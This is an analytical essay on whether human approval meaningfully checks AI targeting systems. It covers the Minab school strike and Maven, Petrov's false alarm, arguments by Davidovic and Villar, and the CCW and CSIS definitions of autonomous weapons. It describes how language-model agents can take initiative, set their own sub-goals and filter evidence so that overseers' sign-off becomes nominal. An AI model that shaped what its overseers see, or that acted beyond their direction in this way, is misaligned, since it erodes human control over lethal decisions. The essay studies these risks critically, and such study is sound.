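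The process also involved plenty of people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how such targets normally reach a strike list. The military selects them in advance, sometimes by years, and its lawyers scrutinise the list. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look over the targets again and can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images if something seems odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab, and reviewers who had only the old record would have seen little reason to.

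This is why adding reviewers can achieve so little. If three people each catch half of the errors that reach them, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 12 of 100 errors get through. But if the errors come from an out-of-date database that all three check against, all 100 get through with three signatures each.

#### What Maven contributed

Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists rather than AI. They said the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets, and the base at Minab was neither. Albergotti argues that software would have been less likely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school.

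By October, Bloomberg had reported a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a Guard Corps facility and that Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. They thought some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

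These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. The mistake was in the database before Maven used it, so it makes sense to say people caused it. Maven then seems to have put the site on a list that staff trusted too much, and produced that list in minutes instead of hours. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike. Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision, and he is very likely right. The approval rule was probably met at Minab, but it did not prevent the strike on the school.

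In July, three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If the sources are right, officials overruled software that gave them a reason to doubt the target, because checking would have taken time. That doesn't fit the usual picture of people trusting a machine too much.

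According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a civilian use, but it still can't correct the underlying databases. Central Command has also brought in more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

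In effect, software now checks a list that people approved. That could work well, because a program can compare every site with public maps without lapses in attention, but only if someone has to deal with any warning before the strike can go ahead. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, people could click past the warning.

### People who stopped a false alarm

Stanislav Petrov is the most famous example of a person who stopped a machine's error. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet Union's satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to pass warnings up the chain of command. He reported a malfunction instead, and no missiles arrived. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

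Petrov had information the satellites did not provide. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. As an engineer, he knew the system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not yet have confirmed missiles still beyond the horizon. He later said he had thought the odds were about even, so luck played some part.

Officers at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, had better evidence when their computers displayed a massive Soviet attack on 9 November 1979. A training scenario had entered the live system. The officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that none had detected anything, and ruled out an attack within minutes.

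In both cases the people deciding could draw on information that the faulty system had not produced. They had little time, which suggests that a few minutes with a second source are more useful than an hour with the first. The analyst who questioned the Minab site had better evidence than Petrov, and years to spare, but could only raise a concern in a process that could continue without anyone answering it.

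Few officers who approve targets are likely to act as Petrov did. He had reason to doubt the 1983 alarm because it showed only five missiles, an implausibly small attack. One wrong nomination in a list of 1,000 looks much like the other 999. Everyone also understood the stakes in 1983, whereas an officer in the third hour of a shift may not feel that any one click matters much. Petrov is famous because he was right, but people who refuse to believe a correct warning can also do great harm.

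### What turns approval into a check

An approver needs enough time to check whether the software has identified the target correctly. Twenty seconds is enough to notice that a target is a child, but not to trace the history of a phone number or compare two satellite images. The time needed depends on the target, and a headquarters could reasonably spend one minute on a warship at sea and an hour on a building in a town. But it should not make reviewers work faster whenever the software nominates more targets.

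Time is useful only if the officer can use it to check independent evidence, meaning evidence whose errors have a different source from the software's. The original drone video is better than a label derived from it, but it won't reveal that an intelligence file is ten years old, while a current map might. Armies can also protect independence as the experiments did, by having officers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Software that plans can weaken this protection, because an agent that picks the images and writes the summary also determines what the officer has to judge.

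The officer must also be free to refuse in practice, which takes more than a formal option to reject a target. At Minab, officials could apparently set the warnings aside for expediency, and with Lavender, officers had a general permission to accept. In both cases, going ahead was easier than checking. An officer is freer if a doubt is enough to hold a strike, if anyone who overrules that doubt has to justify doing so, and if nobody counts refusals as lost productivity. The commander has to accept that some refusals will be mistakes. In the example of 1,000 nominations, even the best officer turned down 45 legitimate targets.

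Human approval is a weak check if the officer lacks accurate information, enough time or the power to stop the strike. A well-rested officer with all day to decide will still approve a strike on a school if the file wrongly identifies it as a military target. The strike will also go ahead if the officer needed five more minutes to discover the error, or knows the target is a school but can't stop it. Approval can therefore be an effective check in one headquarters and not in another, even under the same rule and with the same software.

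### Whether people do better without the software

Defenders of AI targeting reply that people have always hit the wrong targets. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own mistaken judgment. Albergotti compares AI targeting to self-driving cars, which have horrific accidents but, in his view, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers.

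This is a good reason not to blame software for every mistake in a war that uses it, but it is awkward for the approval reading. If the software is more accurate than the officer, giving the officer the final decision may do more harm than good, as it did on the *Vincennes*, where the human decision was the error. Approval improves the outcome only when the officer catches the software's mistakes. An officer who is less accurate than the software overall could still do this, but that claim needs evidence.

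Machines can also be worse than people. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The system has probably improved since then. The figures also don't distinguish tanks that Maven missed from tractors that it mistook for tanks, and only the second kind of error puts civilians on a target list.

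In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early uses of Maven and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. In one case, the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and severed the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim. The software apparently worked, since there really was a vehicle, but people had to judge who was inside it.

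Shabibi also found that civilian harm rose after Maven's arrival in Somalia in December 2017, but that doesn't show that Maven caused it. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year, and the number of strikes climbed steeply. The military keeps secret how many of its strikes Maven assisted, so outsiders can't separate those strikes from the rest.

A fair comparison would start with a set of sites whose true use is known, for instance from later ground visits, and include some schools and clinics that look military from above. One group of analysts would judge the sites without software. The software would also judge them on its own. A second group would approve or refuse the software's nominations, as officers do now, and a third would record its own judgments before seeing the software's. The researchers would then compare how many wrong sites each arrangement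 approved, how many correct ones it refused and how long it took. If the second group did no better than the software alone, the approver would make no difference.

Even a clear result would not account for the number of strikes. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, according to work that Kahn and colleagues cite. Armies can use the freed staff to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. If they strike more, the number of wrong strikes can rise even as the error rate falls, as with the headquarters that accepts 300 proposals instead of 100 because an officer checks them. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the extra strikes were worth making, which accuracy figures don't measure.

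An army could measure its own approvers much sooner than this. Airports already test their X-ray screeners by adding images of fake weapons to scans of real bags and recording who notices. A headquarters could mix known schools and hospitals into the queue of nominated targets and count how many its officers refuse. The system would have to withdraw each planted nomination as soon as the officer decided, and keep it from ever reaching a weapon. This would give a figure for c, the share of errors that officers catch, on which the case for approval depends.

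## What targeting software settles before a person is asked

A headquarters can plant known schools in its target queue to test whether officers notice a school when the evidence is on their screens, but this doesn't show how they would have judged evidence they never saw. Before an officer sees a target, someone has chosen which images to collect, which reports to believe and which facts to put in the summary. Analysts, lawyers and planners used to make nearly all of these choices. If a language-model agent makes them instead, the officer still makes the final decision, but based on evidence the agent selected.

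Jovana Davidovic, a senior researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks this makes some agents unfit for the kill chain, no matter who gives final approval. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, she argues this about agents that combine reports from many sources into one picture of the battlefield, known as data fusion, and agents that manage a battle from that picture.

### Four judgments that move to the machine

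Davidovic's example is Lattice, command software from Anduril that connects drones, cameras, radars and watchtowers. Lattice converts their data into a common form, filters out noise and ranks what is left. It can also recommend sending a drone where its information is poor, and pass orders to vehicles and weapons. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that a language model runs Lattice, so she asks what would change if one did.

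In older fusion software, programmers decide in advance what deserves attention, such as an object crossing a perimeter. Every sensor has to use the same coordinates and labels. When sensors disagree, the software probably just displays the most confident reading, perhaps with a count of how many other sensors agree. A commander cannot search for something new in the middle of an operation.

A language-model agent could take the new goal in ordinary words and plan its own search. It could also reconcile conflicting readings. Suppose a radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera tracker measures it at 38. Older software might need a hand-written rule for that pair of sensors to avoid showing two vehicles. The agent could work out that both sensors are following the same vehicle, with different delays and from different angles.

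Davidovic traces these abilities to four features and argues that each takes authority from people. She uses "authority" to mean both the power to make choices that matter morally and legally and the duty to form sound beliefs to base them on.

The first feature is initiative. An agent whose confidence is too low to nominate a vehicle can send another sensor or change its method of analysis without going back to the operator. If it has a record that tree shade altered the colour of a similar vehicle last time, it may accept a lower level of confidence. So the agent judges both when the evidence is good enough and when to consult a person. Programmers can write a rule about when it must ask, but if the language model applies the rule, the model still determines what the rule requires in a given case.

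The agent can interpret material that nobody has labelled. It can read a patrol's note about enemy vehicles near a tree line at dusk, match it with odd heat readings from the night before and flag a likely threat. If drone video shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a small convoy and an intercepted fuel request suggests some other number, the agent might treat the mismatch as important. Without the agent, an intelligence analyst would have decided what the three reports meant together. Davidovic adds that language models are partly random and their workings are hard to see, which makes it harder to say who should be held responsible for a bad interpretation.

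Agents also break goals into sub-goals. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might divide the job into watching the airspace, identifying threats and coordinating interceptors, then reorder these tasks when a new track appears on the radar. In doing so, it forms its own interpretation of what the commander and its developers wanted.

Finally, dynamic memory lets the agent interpret new data using what it has already seen and done. It may rate an area as low-threat, then raise the rating six hours later because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush. Two situations that look identical to an officer can therefore produce different recommendations, and the officer can't easily tell whether the agent used extra information or made a mistake.

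### Finding the hostage

Davidovic imagines a commander who thinks there is a hostage on one of a group of trucks and tells the agent to work out which. Three cameras have picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and the agent gives a probable answer with its reasons. She doesn't describe the steps the agent takes to reach that answer. Suppose the trucks belong to an armed group, and the commander wants to rescue the hostage and attack the other trucks. The agent might then reach its answer like this.

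| What the agent settles | Feature | What an analyst might have asked |
|---|---|---|
| "These trucks" means the eight that left a compound after noon | Interpretation | What about the one that left at 11.50? |
| It will look for a blue jacket, because the hostage wore one in a photograph | Sub-goals | Could the captors have changed the hostage's clothes? |
| After a glimpse of blue on truck 3, it keeps three cameras there | Initiative | Who is watching the other seven? |
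| It ignores a fourth camera that gave false colours last week | Memory | Has someone repaired it? |
| It counts the three sightings as separate pieces of evidence | Interpretation | Are all three cameras looking at the same tarpaulin? |
| It stops searching at 97 per cent | Initiative | Is that enough when a hostage's life is at stake? |
| It shows truck 3, two clear stills and an option to strike truck 1 | Sub-goals | Which truck is the next most likely? |

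The fifth choice alone can change the answer. With eight trucks and no other information, the odds that the hostage is on truck 3 are 1 to 7. Suppose a camera picks up blue six times in ten if the hostage is aboard, and one time in ten if not. Each independent sighting then multiplies the odds by six, so three sightings raise them to 216 to 7, a probability of 97 per cent. But if the cameras all saw the same patch of blue, they count as one sighting, and the odds are 6 to 7, or 46 per cent.

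The commander, meanwhile, is deciding whether to strike truck 1. The chance that the hostage is on it is 1 in 223 if the sightings are independent and 1 in 13 if they are not. A careful commander could think to ask whether the cameras were independent, but nothing on the screen is false, and two clear stills of something blue give no reason to ask.

### The prosecutor and the police officer

People who hold the approval reading will reply that the commander still decides. The agent can propose a strike on truck 1, but nobody attacks the truck until a person agrees.

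Davidovic answers that consent can be a necessary cause of a strike without explaining it. She wants human judgment to be part of the reason an aircraft hits one truck and not another. She compares the person who consents to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a witness saw someone like the suspect nearby and that the suspect has the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video supporting the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers, but the officer's selective report is the main reason for the mistake. Davidovic thinks strikes depend in the same way on the aims of the mission and the data about targets and available weapons, and the agents she describes would process both.

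Davidovic considers two other places where human judgment might enter. Developers and testers exercise it before an agent enters service. She accepts that people needn't decide every step, but thinks their judgment can become too remote to count. An agent that sets its own sub-goals and revises its plan from memory may do things that neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's would explain. People could also supervise the agent as it works. She takes this suggestion more seriously, but expects the agent to process too much for anyone to follow, so other software would have to supervise it. The people in charge of that software would judge whether it worked properly, not whether there was a hostage on the truck.

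#### Human staff filter too

Davidovic's comparison is awkward because the filter in it is a person. Commanders have always relied on staff who decide what they see, and people produced the outdated file on the school in Minab. If someone else's filtering is enough to remove judgment from the final decision, it did so long before anyone built an AI agent.

She could say that a human staff at least puts human judgment somewhere in the explanation. Investigators can question the police officer, who had a duty to hand over the video and can be punished for hiding it. An agent has no such duty, and the person who configured it months earlier may never have thought about hostages. This is a good answer if human judgment is meant to make someone responsible, or if human dignity requires a person to weigh a life before anyone takes it. Davidovic lists both among the reasons people give for wanting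 human judgment, but she also lists safety. The answer is much weaker on safety, because an agent might overlook an alibi less often than a tired analyst.

A staff also has several people with separate jobs, and a lawyer or weaponeer who doubts the intelligence can say so. If one agent reads the intelligence, picks the munition and drafts the summary, people have fewer chances to raise a doubt. If many headquarters use the same model, they will probably share its blind spots. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that friction in military decisions used to force people to pause and reflect, and that AI erodes it. But people with separate jobs may still hold the same view, as Minab suggests.

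Speed makes it harder to check a summary. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites a think-tank report that says one system could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If a team of 20 divided them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That leaves little time to phone an analyst, even if one is still involved.

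Software also has advantages as a filter. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that agents could reduce groupthink and favour-chasing in military planning. A staff officer who knows the general wants to attack may leave out an inconvenient fact to protect their career. An agent has no career to protect, though one trained on approved plans may learn the same habit. Engineers can also test an agent in ways nobody could test a staff. They could plant a second patch of blue on truck 6, run the same request a thousand times and count how often the summary mentions it.

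A commander's ability to check the summary against the evidence probably matters more than whether a person or a program wrote it. An analyst can admit that nobody looked at the other seven trucks. An agent can also be asked about them, but its answer comes from the system that wrote the summary and may not match what that system did. An article in The Cipher Brief urges the Pentagon to demand software that logs why it chose one course of action over another. Such a log would be most useful if it also recorded where the sensors pointed, because that record doesn't depend on the model's account of what it did.

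### What Davidovic would do instead

Davidovic concludes that a human sign-off is little more than "window-dressing" when AI agents fuse the data. But she thinks people can still reduce the risks of older kinds of military AI, such as software that recognises objects for a weapon that flies into its target.

The phrase is too strong to describe some commanders. A commander who refuses to strike any truck until a scout has seen the hostage may save a life, even if the agent made mistakes. The phrase fits much better when the commander has only the summary and no time to send a scout.

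Davidovic rejects a ban on agents for these uses as unrealistic, because armies and companies already have them. She thinks it is still worth settling whether a ban would be right in an ideal world, since the answer could affect how governments regulate the agents they don't ban. For now, she wants policymakers to stop treating human judgment as the central safeguard where it can't work, because this distracts them from safeguards that might work. She also wants new ways of testing agents, including attempts to make them fail, trials in real conditions and tests of people and agents working together.

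Her third proposal is better oversight, including parts of the system that no language model interprets and "counterfactual real-time processing". She doesn't define that phrase, but one version would rerun the hostage search with a single assumption changed. Treating the three cameras as one would lower the figure on the screen from 97 per cent to 46, and a fixed rule could require the software to show the commander both numbers. This would restore some human judgment, because people would choose the rule and the commander could weigh the two figures.

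Last, she wants to limit how far human judgment may be from the outcome, with the limit depending on why people want that judgment. If the purpose is responsibility, the limit might follow how courts and ordinary speakers trace causes. Someone who oversees the software that oversees the agent would need different training and a different kind of responsibility from someone who judges targets. All this is still quite abstract, and a government could save time by taking up her advice to rely less on human judgment while putting off the expensive testing.

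### Software that only sorts

A plain classifier has none of Davidovic's four features, so an army that accepted her argument might go back to classifiers and expect its officers to exercise judgment again.

Rosa Villar's article *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (April 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, objects to decision-support systems that generate target profiles, whether or not they plan anything. Like the Red Cross, she points out that the law requires judgments about particular circumstances, such as whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting at that moment. A machine-learning system instead finds features that tend to occur together and proposes people or objects that share them. Those features may predict well and still have no bearing on the legal question. The operator then sees a profile that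 is ready for attack but lacks the context that would have given the data meaning.

Villar doesn't object to software that only presents the information it has gathered, because people can then assess for themselves who or what is a lawful target. Suppose one program maps where 300 phones have been this week. An analyst sees that one phone goes every morning to a building the army believes is a weapons store, looks up the address and finds a bakery on the ground floor. Another program gives the phone's owner a score of 87 out of 100 because the owner's movements and contacts resemble those of known fighters. The officer who receives the score doesn't learn about the bakery. Neither program has goals. Lavender, as its users described it, worked like the scoring program.

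Presenting and profiling are harder to separate than Villar's argument requires. No headquarters can display everything it collects, so someone has to choose what goes on the map, and a map of phones without shops would also have hidden the bakery. A box drawn around an object and labeled "launcher" is partly a display and partly a judgment about what the object is. An officer given the score, the week's movements and an hour to study them could still make a real assessment. Villar's argument is stronger for officers who get only the score.

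Annett and Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University, think the problem starts at about the same point. They sort military AI into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, software gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations, and the person keeps analytical control. At the second, it ranks options and shapes courses of action, and they expect its framing to affect people before deliberation begins. Software carries out actions on its own only from the third level up. They say that early intelligence and surveillance systems have already narrowed people's choices in this way, but they name no example.

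Villar thinks the software can't take in context, but the agents Davidovic describes take in a great deal of it. They read patrol notes and remember ambushes, so they take over judgments that used to need a person. A more capable agent could therefore resolve much of Villar's complaint while worsening the problem Davidovic raises.

The two arguments together cover different ground, as their likely verdicts on four kinds of software show.

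| | Presents information | Produces target profiles |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed program** | Map of phone locations: neither objects | Score for each phone's owner: Villar objects |
| **Language-model agent** | Agent that searches for images and lays them out: Davidovic objects | Agent that finds the truck and offers a strike: both object |

An officer can lose the chance to judge because an agent has decided what the request meant, where to look and when to stop, or because a fixed program has turned the evidence into a verdict. A force that followed the no-agency reading would give up everything in the bottom row but could keep the scoring program. It would still gain something, because engineers can write down what a fixed program does and test it on the same cases next year.

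### What is in service and what is planned

Armies are further along with scoring software than with agents. In September, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported a Pentagon official's count of the platform's users. The count includes people who use the platform for any purpose, not just those who use the agents it can host.

Much of the reported use of military agents is outside targeting. During the war with Iran, technical experts working alongside US Transportation Command staff prototyped dozens of apps, and some of the uses involved AI bots, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). The US Army's cyber command is expanding its use of agents to run networks. One of its task forces has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents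 for network operations* (2026), though the phrase suggests a plan more than a working team. An official who handles intelligence security told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were starting to deploy agents, that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge, and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

The public evidence on targeting itself consists mostly of announcements. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth made Agent Network one of seven priority projects and gave each six months to produce a first demonstration. MeriTalk reports that Agent Network launched on 25 June, two weeks before that deadline, and describes agents under human supervision that help with planning, predictive targeting and decisions. The department named the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners, but not Central Command, which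 ran the campaign against Iran, and it named no operation in which a commander had used the system. It also promised testing "throughout development and fielding", so the launch probably marked an early stage.

The strategy is hard to reconcile with the testing Davidovic wants. Hegseth ordered officials to measure the projects by how fast they deploy, and wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", a term he left undefined. He also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. Testers who had spent months learning how an agent responds to commanders' requests would have to start again, at least in part, each time the model changed.

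The Pentagon is also paying for software that turns a commander's words into orders for machines. On 13 January, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a $100 million prize contest for an "orchestrator" to direct fleets of autonomous vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, quoted by DIU (2026), wanted people to command it in plain language by stating the effects they want, constraints, timing and priorities. He added that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. Davidovic thinks language-model agents are the obvious way to build one, and perhaps the only way.

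One use of a language model in the contest was much narrower. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, with no part in weapons integration or targeting authority. How much this limits the model depends on how specific the orders are. The model has little to interpret in "Send drone 4 to the bridge", but it would have to work out most of the plan for "Keep the bridge usable until dawn", which is closer to what Donovan described.

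In November the Pentagon announced progress on software that lets one operator direct a mixed drone fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Companies developed and demonstrated the software in a contest, and the announcement did not indicate that combat units had it. The US Army is also still prototyping AI for its next command system. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes the aim as "human decisions at machine speed".

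#### Britain

Britain's best-known project is Asgard, an army network that connects sensors to artillery, rockets and other weapons so that commanders can find and strike targets faster. It belongs to the Digital Targeting Web, a £1 billion programme to do the same across all the armed forces. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* quotes a reporter at an official briefing who said the prototype used "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools". That wording suggests software that proposes targets rather than a language-model agent, so Villar's objection applies to Asgard more clearly than Davidovic's does.

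British policy, as quoted by The Cove, promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Asgard could meet that promise on paper by asking a soldier to approve each recommendation. The government that took office in 2026 has since raised its ambitions, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). In November, Overton objected in *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) that the Ministry of Defence fails to record the civilian harm it causes. If so, the ministry will struggle to tell whether software that recommends targets makes its strikes better or worse.

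#### A Brazilian design with a gate

Researchers at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology have published a more detailed design for how an army might combine agents with human approval than any of these governments has. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), an officer sends a request to a coordinating agent, which divides it into subtasks for specialised agents. Each specialised agent can reach only certain data and tools. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect.

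What the agents may do depends on the work. For administration, they may query and combine data that isn't sensitive, and write reports. For strategy, they may only produce analyses and scenarios. In a theatre of operations, they may correlate information and propose courses of action, which the commander must approve. At the tactical level, they may give only alerts and suggestions, and people keep direct control of anything that acts on a weapon. When agents help to rank targets, they use criteria the command has set beforehand. Each recommendation comes with its chain of evidence, so an officer can check it against the sources.

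Braga and colleagues have not built a prototype, and they cite research finding that language-model agents become much less reliable over long tasks as errors accumulate. The hostage search involved seven choices. An agent that got each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, would get all seven right only about 70 per cent of the time. An officer asked for approval at the end would catch the other 30 per cent only if they could see which choice had gone wrong.

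They propose to judge a future prototype partly by the share of recommendations with a complete chain of evidence, how long officers take to approve recommendations, and how often officers overrule them. They count the last two as drawbacks of human oversight. But an officer who takes longer may be doing the checking that the approval step is for, and a complete chain covers only the evidence that the agent used. In the hostage search, it would lead back to three cameras that had in fact recorded something blue. The officer would also need a record of what the agent passed over, including the seven trucks that nobody was watching.

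## Which of the two limits can be written into a rule and kept

Braga and colleagues' design uses both limits, combining human approval with restrictions on what each agent can reach. Engineers can build both into software they control, but a government has to write them into rules that other people will have to apply to software that doesn't exist yet, and keep applying when a war is going badly.

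### A rule that names an event

An approval rule is easy to write because it is about a specific event. A single sentence could require that a named person approve an attack on a target before anyone releases a weapon against it. The hard cases are mostly about how broad a "target" may be and how long an approval lasts, and lawyers know how to deal with such questions. For example, an approval could lapse after 20 minutes or once the target has moved a kilometre, which would cover the tanks that scatter while the drones are on their way.

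The main international talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), have produced something looser. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted a report that describes such a system in paragraph 25. The international lawyer Aurel Sari gives the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The system consists of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together", and it "is capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target, with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

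The American definition depends on whether a person intervenes, not on whether the software plans, remembers or sets itself sub-goals. It therefore puts the Harpy and Fury in the same category, and puts a language-model agent that plans strikes but cannot fire without an officer's signature in the other. Most rival definitions work the same way. In a separate working paper, Sari (2026) compares the American definition with others that also depend on the absence of a human or an operator.

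The wording changed considerably in the final year. CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the December draft, required the weapon and its technical parts to be "functionally integrated" and referred to a lack of intervention by a human operator "in the execution of these tasks". The chair was still circulating suggestions for the paragraph on 31 August, the first day of the last session, according to the document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

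The chair told delegates that the new formula means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it. Under the old formula, a part counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that supplies a missile battery with wind data would not count, since the battery can fire without it. Parts can "operate together" much more loosely than that. In a network, one drone may spot a vehicle, a distant program may confirm it and any of several launchers may attack it. These roles may change from hour to hour, so nobody could list in advance which parts make up the weapon. On a literal reading, a sensor might count just because it could supply data for an autonomous attack, and states might then have to give it the legal review they carry out on new weapons. Sari finds it unclear whether the drafters intended this.

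The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had concluded from an earlier draft that decision-support systems fell outside the definition. That is probably still true of software that only makes lists, but it is less certain for software with a live connection to launchers.

The words "is capable of" may turn out to be the most useful in the paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair put on record before the group adopted its report that these words refer to what a system can do, regardless of its design purpose or primary function. A drone that could run a whole attack alone would therefore meet the definition even if its crew approved every strike, and an army could not take it out of the category by changing a setting. But the group did not settle how much work a system could need before it gained a capability and still count as having it.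 If a programmer would need an afternoon to connect a targeting platform to a launcher, it is hard to say whether the platform is capable of firing.

The chair also dealt with weapons sent against a group. People's choice of target counts only if they picked out the group themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the machine decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon still falls within the definition.

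Before the last session, the ICRC (2026) called the July draft of the paragraph workable and urged states not to narrow it. The rules built on the definition are weaker than the definition. They require control and human judgment, but not a person's approval for each strike. Türkiye said for the record that it does not read the rules as requiring constant direct control, or as ruling out autonomous functions within limits a person authorised beforehand. A week later, in the preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate wanted states to decide for themselves what form control should take. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute.

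Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then proposed that the review conference in November start negotiating a rulebook. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so the blame in the title comes from one side, but the account of the changes is specific. At about two in the morning, the draft would have had states negotiate an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The countries agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The CCW works by consensus, so any one country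 could have blocked a stronger commitment.

Every state in the group had accepted the definition of an unapproved strike in paragraph 25 two months before the November proposal failed. The governments that refused to ban such strikes therefore did so for reasons other than the definition.

### Counting software as a weapon system

In July 2026 CSIS proposed a different fix, for the American directive that the Pentagon is due to revise. Its analysts object that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or the missile, although the software that commands the drones increasingly selects the targets. They would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent", whether in a munition or in command software, that "once activated is capable of selecting and engaging targets" with no further intervention by a human operator.

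The proposal would widen what the directive covers. The requirement that people be able to inspect and explain the technology now applies only to weapon systems, and a program that produces lists arguably isn't one. If command software counted as a weapon system, its makers would have to meet that requirement, and reviewers would examine the software that does much of the choosing. CSIS wants the directive to cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill.

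But whether such software counts as autonomous would still depend on what the operator does. Suppose an agent picks 40 radars, assigns the aircraft and munitions and writes the timetable, and an officer presses a button for each radar. An operator has intervened 40 times, so the agent is not autonomous under the proposal. If the same software fired without the button, it would be autonomous, even though it did the same amount of planning. The word "agent" in the definition doesn't help, because the definition includes no test of agency, and a Harpy would qualify as easily as a language model.

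CSIS wants the United States to build this command software quickly. It warns that caution has drawbacks while Russia learns from each engagement, and it expects people to move from approving drones' attacks to supervising them. A definition that covers the software would give officials a way to regulate that move but wouldn't stop it.

### What a rule against agency would have to name

A rule limiting agency would have to name features of software instead of an act by an officer. It might prohibit software that helps choose targets from planning more than three steps ahead, setting sub-goals that no person has given it, or directing other systems. Each clause names something that distinguishes the planning agent from the classifier, but each has problems.

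A limit on planning is hard to write into a rule because planning has no natural unit. A route-finder may compare paths through 400 junctions and return one line on a map, and it isn't obvious whether that is 400 steps or one. A time limit works no better. A rule against planning more than ten minutes ahead would ban a program that schedules tomorrow's refuelling flights but allow an agent that plans a nine-minute raid.

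Software can also pursue a distant goal while looking only one step ahead. Suppose an agent has until dawn to blind the enemy's air defences. Before each step, it compares its options using a trained estimate of how likely each is to end in success. It gives 0.61 to photographing radar 2 again, 0.55 to striking radar 1 and 0.48 to jamming radar 5, so it takes the photograph and then scores the next set of options. Its planning horizon is a single step, because the estimates it learned in training already account for later steps, and an inspector would find no list of future steps to count.

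Sub-goals are easier to see when a language model writes them out in ordinary words. But a homing missile also works out an intermediate goal, the point in the sky where it will meet its target, and few people would want to ban it for that. A rule could allow only sub-goals from a list that people have approved. This is sensible, but it gives people limited control because they approve the individual actions and not the sequences an agent builds from them. With 20 permitted actions, an agent can put together 3.2 million different sequences of five (20⁵).

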